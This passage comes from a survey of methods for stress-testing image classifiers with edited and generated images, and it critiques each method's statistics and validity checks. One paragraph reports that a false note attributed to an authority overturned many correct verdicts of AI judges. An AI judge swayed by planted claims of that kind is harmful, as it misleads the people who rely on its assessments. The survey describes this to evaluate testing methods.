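| Blue | Sunny | Rear |
| Blue | Snowy | Front |

This set would reveal a problem with red cars in snow, at least if it occurs when the cars are seen from the rear, but would miss one that occurs only when they are seen from the front, because that problem depends on a combination of three particular values.

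For minivans, the team listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, weather and backgrounds, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, enough to cover every combination of values for any three attributes. One of the combinations with the worst results was a small orange minivan seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest. A transformer classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures "snowplow", although in the team's comparison, changing any one attribute alone had not caused it to misclassify the minivan.

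Metzen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy places than minivans, and because a rear view hides whether the vehicle has a plow on the front. Their explanation fits the additive model of the margin.

The pictures seem to be a fair test. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of them as snowplows, but ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, did so for only 1%, so most of them must have been recognisable as minivans. The failure rates may not carry over to photographs, though. Of 16 real photographs that the team selected to match the description, ConvNeXt-B labelled six as snowplows.

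### Test suites built from captions

A tester can avoid writing an attribute list by taking the attributes from a caption of each seed image. LANCE (2023) was an early example. A captioning model describes the image, and a language model changes one part of the description (the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of image, such as a photograph or painting). A filter removes captions in which the change is too close in meaning to the correct label. An image editor applies the change to the image, and a second filter removes results that do not match the new caption.

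Prabhu and colleagues tested this on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers were already known to rely on context. Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 8.0 points across four classifiers. The structured edits lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.8 points, while replacing random words in the captions lowered it by only 1.0 point. Changes to the background had the largest effect on the probability of the correct class.

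Grouping the edits by class gave more specific results. Moving a person with a seat belt from a car to a bus changed ResNet-50's probability for "seat belt" by 31 points on average. Recolouring the surroundings changed its probability for "howler monkey" by 40 points. Findings like these are more useful than knowing that average accuracy fell by a few points, because a developer can test them on new images.

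Captions are a less systematic source of attributes than a written list. The language model may never change the lighting if the caption doesn't mention it. The model also made the intended type of edit in only 89% of the 500 captions the team checked.

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added a step to keep the edits relevant to the task. The method captions the image, and a language model lists the words in the caption that could change without affecting the correct answer for a stated task. The model generates alternatives and writes a new caption. It might, for example, change a grey car in fog to a white car in snow. An image generator then produces a new picture from the new caption and the outlines in the original image, so objects stay roughly where they were.

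The test used five new versions of 25 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 125,000 new images in total. The average error rate of three ResNets rose from 3.1% on the original images to 47.0% on the new ones. These networks usually misclassify between about a fifth and a third of ImageNet's validation images, so the 3.1% rate is surprisingly low, and the comparison may overstate the increase.

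The checks on the new images also conflict. People judged 299 of 300 randomly chosen images valid, but only 82.7% of a sample that ResNet-18 had misclassified. ResNet-18 misclassified 53.3% of all the new images. If 17.3% of the misclassified images were invalid, then at least 9.2% of all the new images were invalid. A random sample of 300 would then contain about 28 invalid images or more, not one. The two groups of people may have answered different questions or applied different standards.

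Baresi and colleagues use the lower figure to correct the error rate, which gives 47.0% × 0.827 = 38.9%. This accounts for invalid images but not for the effect of the generator itself. They acknowledge that some errors may come from the synthetic look of the images, and they have no control group of images regenerated from unchanged captions.

In their results, the outcome also depended heavily on the seed image. For 33% of the seeds, all five versions caused an error, and for 25%, none did. If each version had independently had a 47% chance of causing an error, all five would have done so for about 2% of seeds and none for about 4%. Five versions of one image therefore provide much less information than edits of five different images.

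The team applied the same method to driving scenes and a segmentation model. The share of pedestrian pixels that the model classified correctly fell from 72% to 38%. This drop may overstate the model's weakness, because the image generator sometimes removed pedestrians while the original labels still marked them as present. This happened in two of the 13 images on which the human checkers agreed.

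### The Goldilocks method

Sivakumar and colleagues designed the Goldilocks method to find difficult images, not to measure the effect of a typical edit. The method begins with a simple caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model writes ten variations that add another object or change the main object's appearance or setting. The captions then go through three stages.

The first is a filter for awkward wording based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a caption of n words or word fragments, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each one in turn,

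perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

The method discards captions with a perplexity of 80 or more. A caption would have a perplexity of 80 if the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 80. An image generator then makes one picture from each remaining caption, and an object detector removes pictures in which it can't find the labelled object. People sometimes disagree with the detector.

In the last stage, the method runs a classifier, called the surrogate, on the remaining pictures and keeps only the one with the highest loss, which usually means the lowest probability for the correct class. The caption of that picture becomes the starting point for the next round, in which the language model has to add a new edit while preserving every earlier one. After three rounds, the dragonfly is perched on a teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

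The team used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested eight other classifiers on five image datasets covering objects, food, cars, scenes and textures. Accuracy fell by roughly 45 points. Vision-language models that answered questions about images lost about 23 points in a similar test.

Adding more edits caused most of the difficulty. In a smaller comparison on ImageNet, four classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one round of edits, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Accuracy fell in the same way with two other image generators, so the pattern is not specific to one generator.

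The synthetic look of the pictures does not explain the drop either. The team included a control that *DILLEMA* lacks, generating pictures from the plain captions, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", without edits. Accuracy on these was at most about one point lower than on real photographs, and sometimes higher. But plain captions tend to produce clear pictures of a single object, so the control can't show whether the edits made some objects hard for people to recognise.

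The final images were harder than some collections built to be difficult. The tested classifiers averaged 27.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because a classifier had failed on them, and 22.6% on three-round Goldilocks images of the same classes. The new method is also faster than LANCE, taking 1.68 minutes per image for three rounds, compared with 19.35 minutes for one LANCE edit.

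But the 45-point drop is not the average effect of a small edit. The method creates a new image in each round instead of editing the seed image. The language model also has instructions to prefer unusual edits and, in later rounds, to add something that distracts from the scene.

Selecting the hardest picture can by itself greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose a classifier has a 10% chance of failing on each edited image, independently of the others. The chance that it fails on at least one of ten images is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who keeps only the hardest image from each set of ten would therefore report an error rate of about 65%, even though the classifier fails on only 10% of edited images.

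The effect on the Goldilocks results is probably smaller, because the filters remove some of the ten pictures and the team tested classifiers other than the one used to choose the images. Some effect remains because the classifiers share many weaknesses.

Adding another object lowered accuracy more than changing the setting or the main object's appearance, and almost as much as making all three kinds of edit together. In some of these errors, the classifier may have correctly named the added object.

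Hard cases help a developer find and fix weaknesses. To estimate how often an edit causes an error, a tester could run the same pipeline for one round, keep a randomly chosen valid picture instead of the hardest one, and compare the results with those for pictures made from the unedited caption.

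## Searching for the attributes a classifier relies on

A planned test covers the attributes that someone thought to list, plus a few found during testing, like SEFAR's teal vehicles. Testers can also work backwards, searching for a change to an image that shifts the classifier's output and then working out which attribute changed. Researchers call the new image a counterfactual explanation because it shows how the original would have had to differ for the classifier to give another answer.

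### Counterfactual images

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, set three conditions for a counterfactual image. The classifier must assign it to a chosen target class, it must look realistic, and it must differ from the seed image as little as possible. In simplified notation, their method looks for the image x that maximises

log p(y | x) − d(x, x₀)

Here x₀ is the seed image, p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the target class y, and d is a penalty that grows with the distance from the seed image. Suppose one candidate reaches a probability of 50% with a penalty of 0.1, a second 90% with 0.5, and a third 99% with 1.0. Their totals are −0.79, −0.61 and −1.01, so the method selects the 90% candidate.

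The formula doesn't require the image to be realistic, and a search over individual pixels tends to end in an adversarial pattern. DiG-IN therefore searches only among images that a diffusion model can generate. It adjusts the model's starting noise and the numbers that represent the prompt, using the classifier's gradients, which show how each small adjustment would change the score.

An earlier method, DiME, used the gradients to steer the picture while it was still being denoised. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that this is difficult because the classifier has to work reliably on noisy images. Some methods give the classifier an estimate of the finished picture instead, but according to *FiRe* (2026), errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable. DiG-IN avoids both problems by scoring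 only finished pictures, but this takes more computation.

DiG-IN penalizes only changes outside the main object, so it can turn a church into a mosque while the street stays the same. This edit changes the correct label, so a classifier that then predicts "mosque" has not made an error.

Augustin and colleagues looked for shortcuts by reversing the mask. They protected the object, let the background change, and raised or lowered the activity of one neuron. For pictures of fiddler crabs, lowering one neuron's activity removed the sand, and the classifier's confidence changed sharply even though the crab hardly changed. In a related test, changes to the water's surface made a classifier label a fireboat and an alligator "great white shark", although both were still clearly visible.

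The team also searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. CLIP was more likely than a conventional ImageNet classifier to label a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge "steel arch bridge". It made the same errors on photographs from a web collection, and it misclassified 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. These photographs are much better evidence than the generated images, because neither the search nor the diffusion model influenced them.

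### Searching without gradients

Computing gradients requires access to the model, which rules out most commercial systems. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) presents DiffEx, which needs only the classifier's scores. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the predicted class.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Possible edits | Search | Main result |
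|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiG-IN | Gradients | Anything the diffusion model can draw | Gradual adjustment of one image | CLIP errors that also occur on real photographs |
| DiffEx | Scores | Attributes listed by a vision-language model | From broad attributes to specific ones, averaged over many images | A collar makes a pet classifier favour "dog" |
| V-CECE | Predicted class | Adding, removing or replacing objects | One edit at a time until the answer changes | Several classifiers need more edits than people do |

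DiffEx begins by showing GPT-4 some sample images and asking for a tree of attributes, such as facial hair with different types of beard below it. An image editor applies each attribute s to a set of images, and the program computes its influence:

I(s) = |average score after the edit − average score before it|

The program keeps the most influential attributes and tries the more specific ones below them. It keeps a specific attribute only if it has more influence than the broader one. This saves a lot of editing, but influence is an average, so it can hide an effect. If a hat raises the "young" score by two points on half the faces and lowers it by two on the other half, its influence is zero.

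Dropping weak attributes early can also miss combinations of them that have a large effect. In one of Kazimi and colleagues' examples, changing lip colour or eye makeup alone barely moved an age classifier's score, but changing both made the classifier rate the person as much younger.

The collar is a plausible shortcut, which the classifier may have learned because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. Many of the other attributes DiffEx found, such as a wildcat's stripes, are part of the animal, and a classifier should use them.

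Kazimi and colleagues also asked 35 people to identify which attribute an edit had changed. They were right 88% of the time with DiffEx and 77% with StylEx, an older method. But the longer preprint, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), reports that participants saw the attribute's name next to DiffEx's pictures but not StylEx's, so we can learn little about the edits from the comparison. Another 50 people rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged, and gave them about 3.2 out of 5. Unwanted changes could therefore explain part of the edits' effect on the classifier's scores.

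### Edits that persuade people and classifiers

V-CECE was designed to compare classifiers with people. In its main test, each classifier labels photographs by whether a car should "stop" or "move". For a "stop" photograph, the program finds the "move" photograph with the most similar objects. It then finds the smallest total change that turns one list of objects into the other. It measures each change with a database of word meanings, so replacing a car with a lorry counts as a smaller change than replacing it with a tree. A diffusion model makes the edits one at a time until the classifier's label changes.

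Spanos and colleagues showed these sequences to 31 people, who marked the step where they thought the correct answer changed. DenseNet, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and Swin are conventional classifiers, while the Claude models are vision-language models that received the question as text.

| Classifier | Average edits until the classifier's answer changed | Average edits until people's answer changed | Images without obvious flaws |
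|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.4 | 2.3 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Swin | 6.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.9 | 1.9 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.5 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning | 4.3 | 2.7 | 70% |

In one example, the first edit removed a car that was blocking the road. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answer to "move". DenseNet changed its answer only after the sixth edit, when a pavement and a building had also disappeared. The first edit was a useful test that DenseNet failed, because it changed the correct answer but not DenseNet's prediction.

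However, the survey's design exaggerates the gap. Each sequence ended when the classifier changed its answer, so people could choose that step or an earlier one, but not a later one. If the classifier switched too soon, people could reply that the answer never changed, but an average number of edits can't include that reply. The late changes may also be reactions to damaged images. Repainting irrelevant parts of the scene the same number of times would be a suitable null edit.

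Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped make the edits by choosing where new objects went and, in some runs, which edit came next. This could have favoured the Claude classifiers. But when the order depended on how common each edit was across the dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still needed only 2.7 edits on average, compared with 5.4 for DenseNet.

The difference between types of classifier may be specific to the driving task. On photographs of everyday scenes such as bedrooms, ResNet-18, an older network, needed about 2.5 edits, and the two Claude models tested needed 2.1 to 3.0. V-CECE therefore gives good reason to doubt these driving classifiers, but not to conclude that conventional classifiers in general need different edits than people do.

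### SAIA, an agent that tests its own conclusions

DiffEx and V-CECE follow a fixed search procedure. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to choose what to try next. Its agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and writes code to run its experiments. It can get the classifier's score for any image, look up the ImageNet pictures with the highest scores, generate or edit images, and use another model to describe what a group of images has in common.

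After some experiments, the agent writes a conclusion, for example that a classifier favours teddy bears in educational settings. It then tests the conclusion in what Li and colleagues call self-reflection:

1. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include a teddy bear, but only the first ten include an educational setting.
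2. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and begins another round of experiments.

In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so the agent revised its conclusion. A run can last up to ten rounds, which cost about $3, but most stop after two to four.

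To test SAIA's conclusions, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted dependencies in 18 categories, including colour, material, setting, and the age or sex of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute. For example, one model gives a bird on a beach the detector's normal score and lowers the score of a bird anywhere else.

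The team measured how often a description correctly predicted whether a new image would score high or low, and this generally rose with each round of self-reflection. SAIA also beat three methods without self-reflection, one of which ran ten separate agents and kept the best answer. But self-reflection works by improving nearly the same measure, so comparing the descriptions with the planted dependency is more informative. For models with strong dependencies, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than the other method's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest gain over the 50% that would mean no difference.

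The gain was larger on five models that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five, while the same kind of agent without self-reflection found both in none of them. If the two agents were equally good, SAIA would get all four successes by chance about one time in 42. On five models where either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one. For the bench, it concluded that the model favoured traditional park benches, which are often wooden, in natural settings.

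Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving. They checked the results on real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives average scores. The CLIP score measures how well the picture matches a text, and the YOLOv8 score is the confidence in a detection.

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
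|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference has the same direction in the real photographs, but the one for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. The difference for teachers is also hard to call a fault, because a classroom is often the best evidence that a person in a photograph is a teacher. A lower CLIP score changes the answer only if another class then scores higher.

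The pedestrian result is more worrying, because a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk is still a pedestrian, and a driving system might well ignore a detection with a confidence of 0.07. However, the team compared different photographs, and the pedestrians away from crosswalks may also have been smaller, further away or partly hidden. Removing the crosswalk from a photograph and leaving the rest unchanged would show whether its absence lowers the confidence.

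### Turning an explanation into a prediction

A search can always produce an explanation that fits the images it used. To show that the explanation is more than a story told afterwards, a tester has to use it to predict new failures. For YOLOv8, the forecast might be:

*In 200 new photographs where the detector finds a pedestrian on a crosswalk, replacing the crosswalk with plain road will make it miss the pedestrian at least ten percentage points more often than repainting a similar patch of road without changing its appearance.*

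The tester must recheck the attributes on new photographs because the search picks whichever ones worked best on the old photographs. If a search tries 200 attributes that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to matter, about ten will look influential. If the tester then tries those ten on new photographs, an average of 0.5 will pass again.

The null edit, repainting plain road, can't reveal a flaw that appears only when the editor removes a crosswalk, such as blurred feet where the stripes used to be. Repeating the test with a second editor, preferably of a different type, makes it less likely that such a flaw explains the result. In Wiles and colleagues' tests with flies, for example, the result depended heavily on the image generator.

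The tester should fix the edit, the number of images and the size of the expected effect in advance. Otherwise, almost any result can seem to confirm some version of the explanation. SAIA generates new test images in each round, which helps, but it can try again up to ten times. If a description must be right on at least 15 of 20 images to pass, one with no predictive value has a 2% chance of passing a single test, but about a 19% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The final description therefore needs one more test, on images that played no part in choosing it.

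If the forecast is wrong, the tester can revise the explanation but then has to test it on another new set. If the forecast is right, the attribute is a cause of errors on that type of image, though not necessarily the only one.

*S²COPE* (2026) describes a test that meets some of these conditions. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration stickers appear mainly beside harmless lesions. The system produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without any labels for the stickers. The researchers then inserted stickers into images of malignant lesions that a classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier misclassified 74.9% of the edited images. Retraining on data with fewer stickers lowered this to 59.9%. A skin-coloured patch of the same size would have been a useful null edit. The stickers were also already a known problem, so this was not a blind prediction.

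### When AI models propose, draw and judge

In SAIA, one language model proposes the attributes and writes the test prompts, an image generator draws the pictures, and other models describe them and judge the final answer. These models probably learned from similar web data, so they may share blind spots. If none of them suggests an attribute, the agent won't test it. But the classifier is separate from these models, so its scores can still show that a conclusion is wrong.

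The image generator can hide a dependency if its pictures vary too little. SAIA's generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. If a tie detector depends on the wearer being a man, nearly all these pictures score high, and the agent has few or no pictures of women to compare them with. Li and colleagues tested this by controlling how often the prompts asked for a man or a woman. SAIA found the dependency every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men.

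DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion, which encodes prompts with part of a CLIP model. If the classifier is also a version of CLIP, both may link the same words to the same misleading features. This is another reason to check the result on real photographs.

A model that judges a conclusion can also be swayed by earlier claims in its context. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of AI judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges had tools and had gathered decisive evidence. Those judges were assessing the work of AI agents, not image classifiers, but SAIA's self-reflection prompt similarly attributes the hypothesis to "a fellow scientist".

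Planted dependencies address part of this problem well because the correct explanation is known. Published explanations are a less reliable standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), who include some of SAIA's developers, had an agent explain parts of language models that people had already studied. The agent seemed to do well, but it could sometimes recall or guess the published explanation, and some of those explanations were doubtful. The agent also did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

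To make guessing harder, Li and colleagues reversed some stereotypes, for instance with an apron detector that favours men. SAIA's descriptions predicted these models' scores less well, although self-reflection still improved the descriptions. The team thinks the language model's expectations led to confirmation bias.

The benchmark still makes the task easier than it would be in practice. SAIA's instructions tell it to look for effects of setting and demographics, and their example is a preference for surfboards on beaches. Most of the planted models follow one clean rule about an easily named attribute, whereas a trained classifier may rely weakly on many attributes that often occur together.

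Planting a dependency through the training data is more realistic. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) does this for medical images, for example by training a classifier for enlarged hearts on data with very few positive X-rays taken from the side. *GH-ESD* (2025) compares methods that look for groups of images with a shared cause of error, and measures what fraction of each method's top ten images belong to such a group. One method, Domino, scored 1.00 on the well-known waterbird photographs but only 0.24 to 0.27 on a collection where the researchers set the strength of the shortcuts.

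## Checking that an edited image is a valid test

A changed answer on an edited image counts against the classifier only if the image is a fair test. The validator, which can be a person or a model, has to settle four questions about each image:

1. Is the original label still correct?
2. Did the requested change happen?
3. Did anything else change that could affect the answer?
4. Does the image belong to the intended domain, the range of images the classifier is meant to handle?

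Many validators check only the label and the requested change. For example, *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates extra training images of rare cases and asks two vision-language models whether the new attribute is present and whether the label still applies. Neither check compares the new image with the original, so an edit meant to give someone red hair could pass even if it also made them look twenty years older.

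### What invalid images do to a failure rate

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and a tester then asks an editor to make the car in each image green. The table sorts the results by what the editor produced.

| Edited image | Images | Classifier changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Green car, everything else the same | 55 | 11 |
| No visible change | 27 | 0 |
| A different kind of vehicle | 8 | 7 |
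| Green car on a different street | 5 | 2 |
| Green car, drawn as a cartoon | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 22 |

The classifier failed 11 of the 55 valid tests, or 20%. A tester who counts every image reports 22%, which is close to 20% only because the counting errors partly cancel out. The 27 unchanged pictures make the classifier look more robust than it is, since it gives the same answer to nearly the same picture. The tester also counts the classifier's seven new answers for the different vehicles as failures, though all seven may be correct. If the eighth vehicle also needs a new label, the tester counts the classifier's unchanged answer as a pass when it is wrong.

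A validator that checks only the label would remove those eight images. The failure rate would then be 15 in 92, or 16%, which is further from the true figure than before.

The two failures on a different street may be real errors, but the tester can't blame them on the colour. The cartoon failures matter only if the classifier has to handle cartoons, and researchers differ on whether unrealistic images are valid tests. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, count an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain, even if it looks unrealistic. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) treats cartoon-like images as arguably invalid even when the object is recognisable. It also reports how often people were unsure about the label, which a forced yes or no would hide.

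### Human studies from 2022 and 2024

Software-testing researchers measured validity before image editing tools that follow written instructions were common. Riccio and Tonella studied five programs that alter or generate images until a classifier gets them wrong. The images were meant to show a handwritten 5, a 5 on a house number plate or a pizza. They recruited 220 people online and had two of them judge each image by choosing a class or marking the image as outside the domain.

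Two automatic validators checked the same images. Each used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the validators rejected images with a large rebuilding error. They passed 84% of the images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time.

These averages don't show the validators' large errors in both directions. One program redrew house numbers in black and white. People accepted 61% of these images as valid, but the validators accepted at most 1%, because the training photographs were in colour. For another program, Sinvad, the validators accepted all 20 pizza images. The two people judging each image agreed on only ten, and found six of those valid.

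A good rebuilding score also doesn't show whether an edited image has kept its label. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. So only about 8% of Sinvad's images were fair tests of the original label, although all of them had passed the validators. Across the five programs, an average of 38% of valid house numbers kept their label. The search probably causes some of these label changes, since turning a 5 into a real 6 is an easy way to change a classifier's answer.

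In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 assessors. They left out automatic validators because these don't take the label into account. The table gives their results for a version of Stable Diffusion, as ranges across two search step sizes.

| Intended object | Valid, according to people | Valid images that kept their label | Both, as a share of all images |
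|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | 92–94% | 49–56% | 45–53% |
| Pizza | 99–100% | 86–93% | 86–92% |

The same generator produced valid images of pizzas far more often than of teddy bears, so a validity rate for one class is a poor predictor of the rate for another. The rates in both studies are also weak evidence about current image editors, because the programs searched for failures by changing pixels or a generator's internal codes, rather than making a requested change that a person could name.

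In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors judged up to 80% of the generated handwritten digits valid. The percentage depended on a setting that limits how unusual the generator's images can be.

### How well models judge edits in 2026

For prompted edits, the validator is now usually a vision-language model. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) reports the closest agreement with people. Three raters judged 440 pictures from five editors, including Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-Edit. The automatic checks matched the majority on 95.5% of pictures under a strict scoring rule and 89.3% under a looser one. All three raters agreed with each other about as often. They used a fixed codebook that covered ambiguous cases, which probably raised agreement. One of the raters was also an author.

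Agreement was lower in *VETO* (2026), where five people judged whether 300 edits had succeeded. Google's Gemini matched the majority on 87.0% of the edits and Qwen, an open model, on 71.9%. Pairs of people agreed 82.1% of the time on average.

Raw agreement flatters a validator when most images fall into one category. If 80% of edits succeed, a validator that passes everything is right 80% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

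κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.37 for Qwen. When the researchers asked Qwen four separate questions and combined the answers, instead of asking everything in one prompt, its agreement fell to 56.5% and its kappa to 0.22.

Models that check edits can be too strict or too lenient. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a five-person majority on roughly 80% of edits and often rejected edits over subtle changes that people accepted. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that vision-language models often report seeing an essential part of an object after an editor has removed it. A validator with this weakness could pass a damaged object as unchanged.

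Newer editors still need checking for unrequested changes. *Is This Edit Correct?* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 editors separately on how well they followed the instruction and how well they preserved the rest of the content. Seedream 4.0, a commercial editor, scored 8.0 out of 10 for following instructions but 3.7 for preservation, and Nano Banana scored 7.6 and 3.6. These scores probably overstate the problem for simple edits. The instructions were deliberately difficult, the preservation score was the lowest of several sub-scores, and the judge was a vision-language model.

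Ding and colleagues also tested whether edits were consistent with the rest of the scene, such as whether clothing suited the weather. No editor passed more than 16.3% of these tests. If an editor adds snow but leaves everyone in beachwear, it has followed the instruction, but the image may not belong to the domain.

### Alavi's audit of editors and validators

Most of these studies compare a validator with human opinion. Alavi could instead check edits against known object outlines, because a program had built the bird and car pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds. Alavi used Qwen2.5-VL as the validator, to assess whether the main object was unchanged and whether the editor had made the requested change. All of Alavi's audits were automatic, with no human check.

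InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-following editor, was given 200 images from each of three collections. The requested edits involved the background, a watermark or a nearby object, so the bird or car should have stayed the same.

| Images | Object redrawn, all edits | Edits the validator accepted | Object redrawn, accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with some watermarks | 75.0% | 32.5% | 38.5% |
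| Birds | 79.0% | 40.0% | 63.7% |
| Cars | 81.0% | 21.5% | 81.4% |

For cars, the validator rejected nearly four-fifths of the edits, but the share with a redrawn car was no lower among the edits it accepted than among all the edits. A high rejection rate can therefore be misleading, because a validator can reject most edits and still be no better than random at filtering out redrawn objects.

Alavi calls these accepted images false accepts, but the percentages measure unwanted changes to the object. The share with a wrong label is probably lower, since a redrawn sparrow may still be a sparrow. A second check, which combined another vision-language model with CLIP, flagged between 43% and 56% of the edits that redrew the object. The other edits may have kept the object's identity, or the check may have missed the change.

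Protecting the object solved most of this problem. When Alavi pasted the original object back after the edit, or had the editor repaint only the area outside it, no accepted edit in these three collections had an altered object. Given the sample sizes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7% to 2.8%.

Editors also sometimes failed to make the requested edit. In the test that repainted the backgrounds of bird pictures, the validator marked the edit as applied in 92.5% of cases, but a separate background classifier found the requested type of background in only 53% of the edits the validator accepted. No editor succeeded in adding or removing a watermark more than 9% of the time.

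Edits that don't make the intended change can hide a serious weakness in a classifier. Suppose a classifier fails on 20% of images when the background changes and on none when it doesn't. If only 53% of the edits change the background, the measured failure rate will be 10.6%.

Edits that have no effect also make edited images less useful for repairing a classifier. Retraining the bird classifier on pictures with generated backgrounds raised its worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact background swaps raised it to 93.5%. Alavi attributes the gap to these ineffective edits rather than to damaged birds, which were rare.

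A validator's errors get much worse when edits are optimised against it. In another experiment, Alavi trained a network to change a classifier's answer with edits that a CLIP validator would accept. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the animal in the cat-and-dog pictures and 92% of those that altered the bird. Some accepted pictures were mostly stripes and green texture, with no cat or dog left. CLIP had to choose between "cat" and "dog", so one of them always received a probability of at least 50%, which was the passing score.

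Adding options such as "random noise" and raising the passing score to 80% made CLIP stricter, but it then rejected 36% of the cat-and-dog edits that had left the animal intact, up from 15%.

### The Goldilocks human study

Goldilocks, the method that keeps the hardest picture in each round, uses an object detector to check that the labelled object is present. To test the detector, Sivakumar and colleagues had seven people judge 699 pictures that had not yet gone through it. They said whether each picture showed the labelled object, the object a classifier had named, both or neither. They agreed with the detector on 521 pictures. The detector passed 79 pictures in which people did not see the labelled object and rejected 99 in which they did.

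The paper's main text reports the result as 84% recall, but a figure caption in the appendix labels it 84% precision. Recall is the detector's pass rate among pictures that contain the object, and precision is the share of passed pictures that contain it. The counts show which label is more likely to be right.

If recall was 84%, the detector correctly passed about 520 pictures, because 520 / (520 + 99) = 0.84. That leaves only one of the 521 agreements for correct rejections, so 99 of the detector's 100 rejections would have been wrong. If precision was 84%, it correctly passed about 415 pictures, because 415 / (415 + 79) = 0.84, and it correctly rejected about 106. Precision is much more plausible, and gives these approximate counts:

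| | Person saw the object | Person did not see it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector passed | 415 | 79 | 494 |
| Detector rejected | 99 | 106 | 205 |
| Total | 514 | 185 | 699 |

The detector lowered the share of pictures without the object from 26% to 16%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the good pictures. These counts give it a kappa of about 0.37, the same as Qwen's in *VETO*, so it is a weak substitute for a human check. But only one person judged each picture, so some of the disagreements may be human mistakes.

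### Why a perfect classifier could score 84%

Suppose 16 of every 100 test pictures lack the labelled object. A perfect classifier names what is really there, so it disagrees with the label on those 16 and scores 84%. For other classifiers, measured accuracy is roughly

accuracy on valid images × (1 − share of invalid images)

If 84% of the edited images are valid, a classifier that is right on 75% of those would score 0.75 × 0.84 = 63% overall. A tester who compared this with the 75% it scored on the original photographs would report a 12-point drop, even though the valid edits did not lower its accuracy. The formula assumes that the classifier never names a missing object. It sometimes will, for instance by guessing "dog sled" from snow and harnesses, and the tester will count the mistake as correct.

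Keeping only the hardest picture of each object can raise the invalid share well above 16%. Suppose five pictures of each object pass the detector, each with an independent 16% chance of lacking the object. A perfect classifier's output differs from the label only when the label is wrong, so the hardest picture will be an invalid one whenever the five include one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, so the perfect classifier would score 42%.

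The effect is smaller with a realistic classifier, because it also fails on some valid pictures. If it fails on a quarter of valid pictures and on every invalid one, and the method keeps one of the failed pictures at random, about 39% of the final pictures will be invalid.

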